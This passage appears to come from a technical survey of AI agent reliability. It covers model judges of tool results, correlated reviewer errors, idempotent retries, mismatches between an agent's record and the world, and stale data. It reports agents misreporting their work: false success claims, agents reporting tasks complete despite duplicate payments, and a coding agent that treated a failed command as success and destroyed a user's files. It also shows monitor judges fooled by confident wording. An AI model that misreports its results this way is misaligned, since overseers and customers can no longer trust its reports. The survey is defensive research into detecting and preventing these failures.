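### Review by a second model

A reviewing model can check things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an approval covers a particular order. But it can judge only from the evidence it receives. Dip and colleagues had a model judge tool results in four settings and measured how often seven agents still gave a wrong count.

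| | The judge advises the agent | Software blocks what the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the transcript | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
| Judge also sees the extra count queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

Without any check, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. The judge needed both the extra queries and software that acted on its verdict. Given the queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault. But when its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the count in 77.4% of flagged runs.

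Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether models can detect false success, where an agent says it has finished a task but hasn't. The study used 9,876 customer service runs from the tau2-bench benchmark and 1,879 runs from AppWorld, in which coding agents operate apps for shopping, payments and email. Both benchmarks judge success by the final state of the databases, regardless of what the agent wrote.

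Advani measured each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each detector scores how likely a run is to be a false success. On tau2-bench, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so someone still has to choose the score at which the detector raises an alarm.

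Five judge models with five different prompts never exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even when they received the full task specification. The best result on AppWorld was 0.54. Confident wording misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended with a claim such as "successfully processed" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened.

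Simple text classifiers did much better, at 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. These programs count words and word pairs, or API calls for AppWorld, and learn which ones go with false success. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge. If people reviewed the 10% of tau2-bench runs that the classifier scored highest, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they used the best judge's scores. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

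The classifier's score of 0.95 does not show that it could find false successes among genuine ones, because all 1,879 AppWorld runs had failed. The classifier only had to separate runs in which the agent recorded a success from those in which it recorded a failure, and the agent's own status entry already distinguishes them.

A classifier of this kind predicts failure from patterns in past runs and does not check the database. If the refund agent writes "You have received your refund" to two customers after identical tool results, both runs get the same score, even if the bank later rejects one of the transfers. The patterns also depend on the setting. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. Advani recommends using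 such classifiers to decide which runs people should review, and checking the environment directly where the stakes are high.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

A reviewer model from another company, like a second copy of the agent's own model, may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

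Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim. If they accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 4% + 0.36 × 16%, or about 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to about 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to about 4.2%. Making reviewers more accurate can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

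Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods read verdicts from the models' internal activations rather than their written answers, so the exact figures may not apply to an ordinary reviewer.

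Adding more reviewers has limited value when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

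Even checking a result with a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two models that return only probabilities over a fixed list of answers. The language models repeated 96.0% of one model's confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half.

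Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on mathematics, logic, puzzles and factual questions. Answers improved more when a model from another model family checked them than when the same model or a related one did. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. It therefore makes sense to choose a reviewer from another family, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than a second, independent confirmation.

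None of these five studies had models review tool results, where the agent and the reviewer also share the same faulty evidence.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the refund agent looks up 1,000 orders and 30 of the results are wrong. A check that catches 60% of wrong results flags 18 of them and misses 12. If it also flags 5% of the 970 correct results, it raises about 49 false alarms, so only about 27% of the results it flags are wrong.

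The same calculation for the two checks that Panthi and Abdelfattah measured shows how much the false-alarm rate matters.

| Check | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, falsely flags 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Schema only: catches 55%, falsely flags 18% | 17 | 175 | 9% |
| Learned rules: catches 79.6%, falsely flags 1.39% | 24 | 13 | 64% |

A supervisor who spends five minutes on each alarm from the first check needs about five and a half hours to find 18 errors. That much review may be reasonable before a payment but wasteful before a routine status email. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, a guide for developers, recommends basing the strictness of each check on how likely and how harmful an error would be. It warns that teams weaken or disable filters that are too broad.

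A second check takes less work if it runs only on the results that the first one flags. The shop could compare the 67 flagged orders with its payment ledger and send a supervisor only those that don't match. This would remove most of the false alarms if the ledger is reliable, but the 12 missed errors would still get through.

### What to do after an alarm

Retrying is worthwhile if the fault may be temporary. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor has instructions to retry once or twice after a timeout or a locked database, and once after malformed or partial data before treating the data as unavailable. It does not retry when permission is denied, because permission will be denied again.

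An agent should automatically retry a call only if the call just reads data. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice, agents repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, versus 0.24 times with SilentGuard. If the order total looks wrong, the refund agent can look up the order again, but it should not repeat the payment call just because the payment result looks odd.

If the fault persists, the agent needs another source, and it helps to tell the agent which tools it could use instead. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor leaves the suspicious result in place and adds a note with the rule it broke and the other tools available. This raised task completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In separate tests, removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, and adding more detail about the fault made no measurable difference.

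A warning was much less effective in Dip and colleagues' tests, where the API gave the same wrong count every time. With a warning from the count check, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. Telling the agents they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With a warning alone, the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gave a wrong count in 11.3% and 53.9% of runs, respectively. Withholding the count left 1.7% of answers wrong for the seven open models and at most 1.4% for the three GPT-5.6 models.

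When SilentGuard withholds a value, the agent often gives no answer. When tool calls were faulty, correct answers from the open models fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because SilentGuard also blocked counts that happened to be right. If a quarter of calls were faulty, an agent using SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an unchecked agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. SilentGuard withholds a value only when the value fails an exact test, such as the count identity. When a value breaks a learned rule, SilentGuard issues a warning instead, since the rule itself may be wrong.

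Asking a person makes sense when that person can find out something the agent cannot. A supervisor may be able to phone the depot, for example. If nobody can confirm the delivery status, the agent should stop before the payment, tell the customer what it could not confirm, and leave the case open. The customer may then wait a few hours longer for a refund she is owed, but the shop can put that delay right more easily than a payment it should not have made.

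## When the record of an action differs from what happened

After an agent acts, it needs to know what its action did, but the tool's response is often its only evidence. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, distinguish the agent's record from the world. The record is the history that the model reads: the task, its past actions and reasoning, and the results that tools returned for those actions, called receipts. The world is the actual state of the databases, files and accounts. The record describes the world, but nothing guarantees that the description is correct.

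The table shows five ways the record of an action can differ from what happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes the first four, but not the fifth, in which the agent misreads a tool's response.

| Cause | What the refund agent's record contains | What is true in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Lost response | "504 Gateway Timeout" | The bank has moved the $120 |
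| Partial write | "Refund complete" | The money has moved, but the shop's database still lists the order as unrefunded |
| Delayed update | An empty list of refunds | The refund went through, but the list is two minutes behind |
| Conflicting change | "Error: order has changed" | A colleague edited the order after the agent read it |
| Failed command read as a success | "Refund issued" in the agent's notes | The payment tool rejected the request |

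### A failed command taken for a success

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer, reportedly destroyed a product manager's files while reorganising a folder. The user, Anuraag Gupta, reported that the agent failed to create a directory and then carried on as if it existed (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1178*).

Vanlightly read the transcript and sets out the steps in a blog post, *Remediation*. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then moved each file to the nonexistent folder, listed the old folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete.

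That listing was a check, but the old folder would be empty whether the agent had moved the files safely or destroyed them. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened, and doing so before the first move could have saved the files.

How the files disappeared is less certain. In Gupta's account, which he wrote with the help of AI, Windows treated the missing folder's name as a new file name, so each file overwrote the one before it. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. The agent wrote that the command "likely failed silently", but it wrote this afterwards, so it is a guess and not independent evidence.

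### A refund that times out

Suppose the parcel really is lost, the shop owes the full $120, and a supervisor has approved the refund. The agent calls the payment tool at 12:05. The bank moves the money, but the connection drops before the response arrives, and the agent receives a timeout error. It would have received the same error if the request had never reached the bank. The customer may get $240 if the agent tries again, or nothing if it gives up.

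*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows a good and a bad response to this problem. An agent had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment returned an error after the money had moved. In one run, the agent looked up its past payments, found the $200 and paid the other seven people. In another, it started again from the first coworker and paid him twice. The task's automatic evaluator missed the extra payment because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

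Retrying an action without checking whether it already took effect often causes duplicates. In *UndoBench* (2026), retrying this way duplicated the effect in 60% and 35% of trials on two payment tasks. On five workflows where neither the service nor the database blocked duplicates, it did so in all 400 trials. The scorer for tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark, can miss such mistakes. According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), an earlier study called Rubicon found that this scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

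### Checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer determines whether an action worked by checking for its effect in the outside world, and it retries the action only if that effect is missing.

The developer first writes a postcondition, a test of what must be true if the action worked. Let *S*′ be the state of the world after the action. The postcondition C(*S*′) equals 1 if every expected effect is present and correct, and 0 otherwise. For recording an invoice, it is

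C(*S*′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number matches the request] ∧ [its amount matches the request],

where ∧ means "and". Checking only that the row exists would miss a partial write that left the amount blank. For the refund, the postcondition could be that the payment ledger shows exactly one refund on order 5512, for $120, to the customer's card.

A verifier then tests the postcondition by reading the database or calling an API, without changing anything. It returns true or false, or unknown if the evidence is inconclusive, such as when a list of refunds may be two minutes out of date.

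The wrapper also gives each action an idempotency key. This is a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The wrapper then follows these steps:

1. Send the action with its key.
2. If the response is a clear success or failure, return it to the agent.
3. If the response is ambiguous, wait and run the verifier.
4. If the verifier returns true, report success. If it returns false, send the action again with the same key. If it returns unknown, go back to the response without resending.

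Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent activated a customer's account and sent one welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. At the highest fault level, the probabilities were 35% for a timeout, 25% for a delayed update, 15% for a partial write and 10% for a conflict. Each row below compares 25 runs without the wrapper and 25 with it.

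| Task | Faults | Success without | Success with | Duplicates without | Duplicates with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

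The drop in duplicates was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of the six settings. The exceptions were customer activation at the low and medium fault levels, with *p*-values of 0.050 and 0.062. The gain in task success was significant only for customer activation at the high fault level.

The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The results therefore show an improvement over blind retrying, which not every agent does by default.

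Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate test on customer activation, an agent that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs and caused duplicates in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% and caused duplicates in 20%, while the full method succeeded in about 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. Mansoor and colleagues treat the last two results as comparable and note that every retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

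### Hard cases for the retry rule

The published algorithm runs the verifier only after an ambiguous response. If a tool reports success after a partial write, the algorithm passes that success to the agent unchecked. The shop should therefore check the postcondition after every refund, including those that appear to have worked.

The postcondition can also leave out the effect that matters. The formula printed for customer activation tests the account's status and activation date but not the number of welcome messages, so a customer who was sent two would pass. This may help explain how the wrapped agent succeeded in 100% of runs at the high fault level while causing duplicates in 20%.

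A delayed update can make the verifier return false when it should return "unknown". Suppose the refund went through at 12:05 and the verifier reads the list of refunds at 12:06, but the list is two minutes behind. The refund is missing from the list, so a simple verifier returns false and the wrapper sends the refund again. Only the idempotency key then prevents a second payment.

The algorithm as printed also returns "failure" after its last retry without reading the response or running the verifier. The experiments allowed one retry per action, so under the printed version every retry would be reported as a failure, even if the money had moved. The code that Mansoor and colleagues ran may differ, but their success rates don't show whether it does, because they measure the state of the world and not what the wrapper reported. Running the verifier once more after the last retry, and returning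 "unknown" if the result is still inconclusive, would fix the algorithm. Without that check, the refund agent might start a new refund to replace one that had worked.

The idempotency key has a similar weakness. Mansoor and colleagues compute it as

*k* = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket),

where a hash turns its inputs into a short code and a time bucket is a fixed interval of the clock. Suppose that each bucket lasts five minutes. If the agent sends the refund at 12:04:50 and computes the key again for a retry at 12:05:10, the retry falls in the next bucket and gets a new key. To the bank, it is a new refund. If requests start at random times, a retry 20 seconds later crosses a boundary in 20 out of 300 cases, or one in 15. The wrapper's own retries reuse the first key, so the danger arises when the agent calls the tool afresh or restarts after a crash.

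A wide time bucket can cause the opposite problem, where two genuine requests are treated as one. If the shop owes two $20 refunds on the same order and the requests are identical, both may get the same key, and the customer then receives only $20. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from chosen input fields and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. This avoids the boundary between buckets, but it could still merge two genuine refunds made on the same day.

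Creating one key for each intended refund and saving it before the first request avoids both problems. Every retry of a refund then uses the same key, and separate refunds use different keys.

### When checking cannot settle the question

A payment request may still be on its way when the agent checks for it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can then guarantee exactly one payment unless there is a known limit on how late the request can take effect.

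The proof compares two situations. In the first, the timed-out request never runs, so the agent must send it again to finish the task, which it always does within some time *T*. In the second, the original request runs after a delay δ. The list of refunds may also be out of date by a time λ. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent sees exactly the same things before its retry in both situations. It therefore retries in both, and in the second the customer receives two refunds.

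If the agent always finishes within five minutes and the list is up to two minutes behind, the agent will issue a second refund when the bank carries out the first one eight minutes after the timeout. If the bank guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can prevent this by waiting for that delay plus the two-minute lag before checking the list. Few APIs document such a limit.

An idempotency key lets the agent retry a request without knowing whether the first attempt went through. If the bank carries out the request at most once per key and returns the original result for repeats, the agent can keep sending the same request with the same key until it gets an answer.

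Li tested this in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated only 0.5% of writes whose response was lost, while weaker models duplicated 18%. But when the request was still on its way, the frontier models created duplicates in 56% of episodes, and when the network delivered a request twice, they did so in 74%. Stronger models therefore help when the evidence is available, but they cannot detect a payment that has not happened yet.

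Adding key support to every write lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. The agents rarely warned anyone about duplicates, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained one.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if it carries a valid key from the original request, or if the evidence proves that the original attempt has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A "not found" result doesn't prove this, because the original may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without appearing in the list yet. A retry without a valid key creates a duplicate in the last two cases.

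Their experiments also suggest that the model should not choose the key. Each prompt contained the valid key, and some added an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* reports that the key had changed in 29 of 66 recoveries in Rubicon's crash-recovery tests. Ordinary code that saves the key and attaches it to each retry avoids this.

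A key protects the shop only while the payment service keeps it. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, tells developers to retry a lost request with the same key and parameters for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. Stripe may delete keys that are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new. Until it deletes a key, it rejects any request that reuses the key with different parameters.

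The service must also save the key reliably. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that stored an event in one database transaction and marked its key as used in another. If the event was saved but the confirmation was lost, the software released the key, so a retry could record the event twice. This finding comes from reading the code, and no such duplicate occurred in the tests. Saving the event and the key's status in the same transaction would prevent the duplicate.

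### Correcting the record

Once someone finds an error in an agent's history, the software can leave the history alone, add a correction or rewrite the mistaken step. Software that summarises a long history makes a similar choice. Pakhomov and colleagues compared these options by stopping agents partway through a task, editing the history and having another model continue the task.

The first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. It started from 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value, which was left in place. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued once from each of four versions of every history, for 2,552 runs in total. Recovery is the share of the next two or three unfinished slots that held the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counts as unfinished.

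| Version of the history | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note about the error and the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The truthful note and the rewritten history both gave the model the right value, but the note improved performance while the rewritten history lowered it by 6.4 points. One possible reason for the loss is that the model doesn't return to a slot after reading that it is finished. This can't fully explain the loss, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points were lost on other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

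Most of the note's benefit came from the slot with the error, which accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained over the uninformative note. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the right value gained 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. Writing either note requires the right value, which the software managing a real agent's history often won't have.

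The truthful note was a message from the user, while the false statement appeared in the agent's own past action. The experiment included no false note or truthful rewriting, so it does not show that truth alone made the difference. In addition, 71% of the runs reached the 24-step limit, and this happened more often after the rewriting than after the note. But the difference between the two edits was already present at six steps, when few runs had ended.

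In the second experiment, on AppWorld's simulated apps, Pakhomov and colleagues froze each task just after a successful database write. They kept the success receipt or replaced it with a failure receipt, and separately kept the write or undid it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from all four combinations on 65 groups of related tasks, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

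| Receipt | The write is missing | The write is present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success receipt lowered completion by about 17 points when it was false and raised it by about 10 when it was true. These effects differ by 27.3 points, with a 97.5% interval from 14.2 to 41.5. Of the eight models tested, from four companies, six had a difference in the same direction at 97.5% confidence, and seven did at 95%.

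A false failure receipt can also cause duplicates. On tasks where the write had added a row to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The type of receipt affected GPT-5.5 less. When the write had taken effect, GPT-5.5 repeated the request in 16% of runs with either receipt.

The receipts differed in content as well as accuracy, which may account for part of the effect. The failure receipt included a statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was the app's normal response and sometimes included useful details. A similar experiment on AgentCE-Bench found a much smaller difference of 3.9 points, and only one individual model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed a clear effect. The planned AppWorld analysis script never ran, so those results come from a replacement script, whose output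 matched that of a second, independent implementation.

These results favour keeping the timeout in the refund agent's history and adding what the shop has since confirmed: "The request at 12:05 timed out. The payment ledger now shows one refund of $120." Replacing the timeout with "Refund issued" before anyone checks the ledger could create the kind of false success receipt that did the most harm in AppWorld.

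Pakhomov and colleagues chose their cases and edits, so the experiments do not measure how often the record differs from the world in practice. The original AgentCE-Bench runs give some idea of the rate on that benchmark. Agents declared 1,074 of the 1,350 runs done, and in 393 of those (37%), the world held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. In the original AppWorld runs, all 72 successful writes had taken effect.

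The AgentCE-Bench receipts correctly reported that the tool had stored the value it received, but the agent had sent the wrong value. The invoice postcondition above would miss this kind of error because it compares the stored amount with the amount the agent requested. Similarly, a $120 refund that overlooked a $40 credit would pass unless the postcondition recalculated the amount owed.

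## Information that has gone out of date

A stale statement was true when recorded but no longer is. The tracking tool's "in transit" status was correct at midnight but stale by noon. An error was false from the start, like the February note of an approval that the supervisor never gave.

Checking a statement when it is recorded can catch an error, but it can't catch a statement that is true then and becomes false later. Because the statement's source and format are still valid, only a later check against current facts can show that it is out of date. An order can change in the seconds between a check and a payment, while a memory may be correct for months before it becomes false.

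### Between the check and the action

Information can go out of date in the seconds between an agent's check and its action, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Suppose the parcel really is lost and the shop owes $120. At 12:05:00 the agent looks up the payment ledger and finds no refund on order 5512. While the model reads the result and writes its payment request, a colleague who has the customer on the phone issues the refund by hand. The agent sends its own refund at 12:05:03, and the customer receives $240. The ledger was right when the agent checked it, and the agent read it correctly. An idempotency key prevents duplicate refunds when a response to the agent's own request is late, but it would not help here because the colleague's refund has a different key.

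Language models lengthen the delay between observing something and acting on it because they take time to choose each step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes this problem in web browser agents. The page can change while the model decides what to click, and the browser has no single operation that both checks the page and acts on it. The paper proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the click.

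In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for tasks where an agent could act on outdated information in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and chat tools. They kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls and read the correct sequence of calls for each. In 56 tasks, an earlier call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. A change between those calls could do harm, but the count doesn't measure how often one would happen.

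They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A state monitor stopped the agent when its calls matched a pair on a list of risky tool pairs, which a model had drawn up from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The descriptions show what a tool does but not what a particular task relies on.

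The third defence fused the check and the action into one tool. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. If other people change an order at random times, about once an hour, a change would fall in the longer gap in about 50 of every 100,000 refunds and in the shorter gap in about two. But the model no longer reads the first result before the second call, so ordinary code must make the decision in between. Code can easily refuse a refund if the ledger already shows one, but it is harder to write code that judges whether a supervisor's message covers the order.

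With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from roughly eight of the 66 tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that Lilienthal and Hong counted by hand. A monitor that detects 14% of vulnerable plans would flag about eight of those 55, so the 12% may be the monitor's count. If so, the true share was much higher.

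### Which changes should stop an action

The simplest defence is to block any action whose inputs have changed since the agent read them. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, object that this also stops harmless actions. They compare three guards that run when the agent writes data. The first blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. The second blocks it if the database has raised the version number of the record the agent read, which happens with every edit. The third blocks it only if the conditions for the action no longer hold.

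| Change between the lookup and the refund | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague refunds the order | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| A colleague adds "customer phoned again" to the order | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| The shop's website logs a visit | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues call a guard precise if it blocks every unsafe action when a change matters and no safe action when it doesn't. Measuring this requires both kinds of change, so they paired harmful and harmless changes for sixteen operations in the database PostgreSQL, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. A second program made each change after the agent's check and before its write.

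| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The first and last columns cover 3,520 scripted decisions per guard, and the middle column covers the 1,600 with a harmless change. The 80% depends on the mix of changes in the test, so it would differ with another mix. With changes arriving at random from sixteen busy programs, the version guard wrongly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

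When the information changed between an ordinary application check and the unconditional write that followed, the check did no better than no guard. With random timing, it let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, compared with as many as 66.0% in one setting without a guard. Checking just before the write therefore removes most of the danger, and making the write itself conditional removes the rest.

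The condition guard catches only the hazards its developer anticipated. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the written conditions did not cover, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it, and all five got past the guard. The version guard is cruder, but it stopped three of them because they happened to change the record. For a $120 refund, a needless block requires little more than another lookup, so the shop could reasonably use both guards.

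The guard should use the version number saved by the software that served the record. When the guard relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, because some models wrote a number they had not been shown, and that number sometimes matched the new version. When the guard used the saved number, no decisions ended in an unsafe write.

The message an agent receives after a block also affects whether it tries again. Four small models retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when the message said only that the version had changed and came with a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried after 1.6% of blocks when the message included the failed condition and its current value. The guard would block the second attempt too, but an agent that has been given the reason can stop and tell the customer that she already has her money.

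### Old notes beside current facts

A memory can be months old when the agent reads it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, treat an outdated note. It measured reliance, the share of cases in which the model acts on the old value.

In the first of two test suites, the model needs the memory to do the task. For example, a user asks for "my usual airline", but the stored airline is out of date and nothing else in the prompt gives the current one. In the second, the prompt also contains the current value from an authoritative source. A calendar might list a meeting in Room B, while an old note lists it in Room A. Each suite has 150 scenarios, and the model picks one of three answers.

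| Model size | No current source | Current source and a plain old note | Current source and an old note dated as newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first column makes the model look worse than it is, because the note was its only evidence and without it the model could only guess. But guessing is right about a third of the time, while following a stale note is almost always wrong, so the model did worse with the note than it would have with no memory.

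The 8-billion-parameter model ignored every plain stale note but followed every note in the most misleading version of the test, where the note appeared newer than the calendar. Larger models seem to have been misled because they read dates more accurately. In a separate test, reliance on the note jumped when it was dated one day later than the current source, and longer gaps added little. Giving the note an official-sounding source had a much weaker effect.

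Preferring the newer of two statements is sensible if the dates are right, but software can attach a new date to an old fact. For example, if the refund agent summarises its February notes on 13 March, the summary may carry the March date. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a related fault in a memory system that lets a model update stored facts. The smaller of two models gave a memory a new label without rewriting its text. Each fact should therefore have one date for when someone last confirmed it and another for when the software last saved it.

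Hu and Ramachandran also compared two remedies for conflicting values. One added the source and date of each item, and the other removed the old item before the prompt was sent to the model. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model size | Both values, unmarked | Both values, with source and date | Old value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
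| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Removing the old value worked best at every size, but the experimenters knew which value was old. A real system has to find this out from a live source or from reliable dates. Adding dates requires less from the software, but the model then has to work out which value is current, and it will get this wrong if the dates are wrong.

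All of these models are far smaller than those behind the leading agents. They also read the calendar entry as text in fixed prompts and never called a live tool. The results may not carry over to large models, but a misleading date had a stronger effect on the two larger models tested, so there is no reason here to assume that size alone solves the problem.

A model can give an outdated answer even when the prompt explains how to tell which fact is current. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong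 answer was the obsolete one.

Often, the outdated answer was true in the real world and the new one was made up. For example, the memory first listed Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and then Thomas Kyd. So some of the effect may come from what the models learned in training. That would not apply to a shop's order numbers and delivery dates, which the models would not have learned in training.

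*Fortunate Recall* (2026) turns the cost of stale material into a formula. If a memory system retrieves harmful stale content for a share π of questions, and answers pass at rate *p*₀ without it and *p*₁ with it, then

P(pass) = (1 − π)*p*₀ + π*p*₁.

The measured pass rates were 0.758 when the system retrieved no stale content and 0.060 when it did. A system that retrieves stale content 8% of the time should therefore pass about 70% of questions, and one that does so 27% of the time should pass about 57%. The predicted difference of 13.3 points is close to the 12 points observed. This calculation assumes that the two pass rates are the same for every system, and the questions for which systems retrieve stale content may also be harder for other reasons.

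### Changes that nobody announces

Removing an old memory is harder when no new statement contradicts it directly. Suppose the shop's memory holds "deliver to her office", and the customer later mentions that she has retired. She has not asked for a new delivery address, but the old one is probably useless.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, with the two relevant conversations hidden among unrelated ones. In half of the test, the old and new statements concern the same thing, such as where a user lives. In the other half, a change in one thing makes information about another out of date. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, an assistant that later suggests a commute should not recommend cycling.

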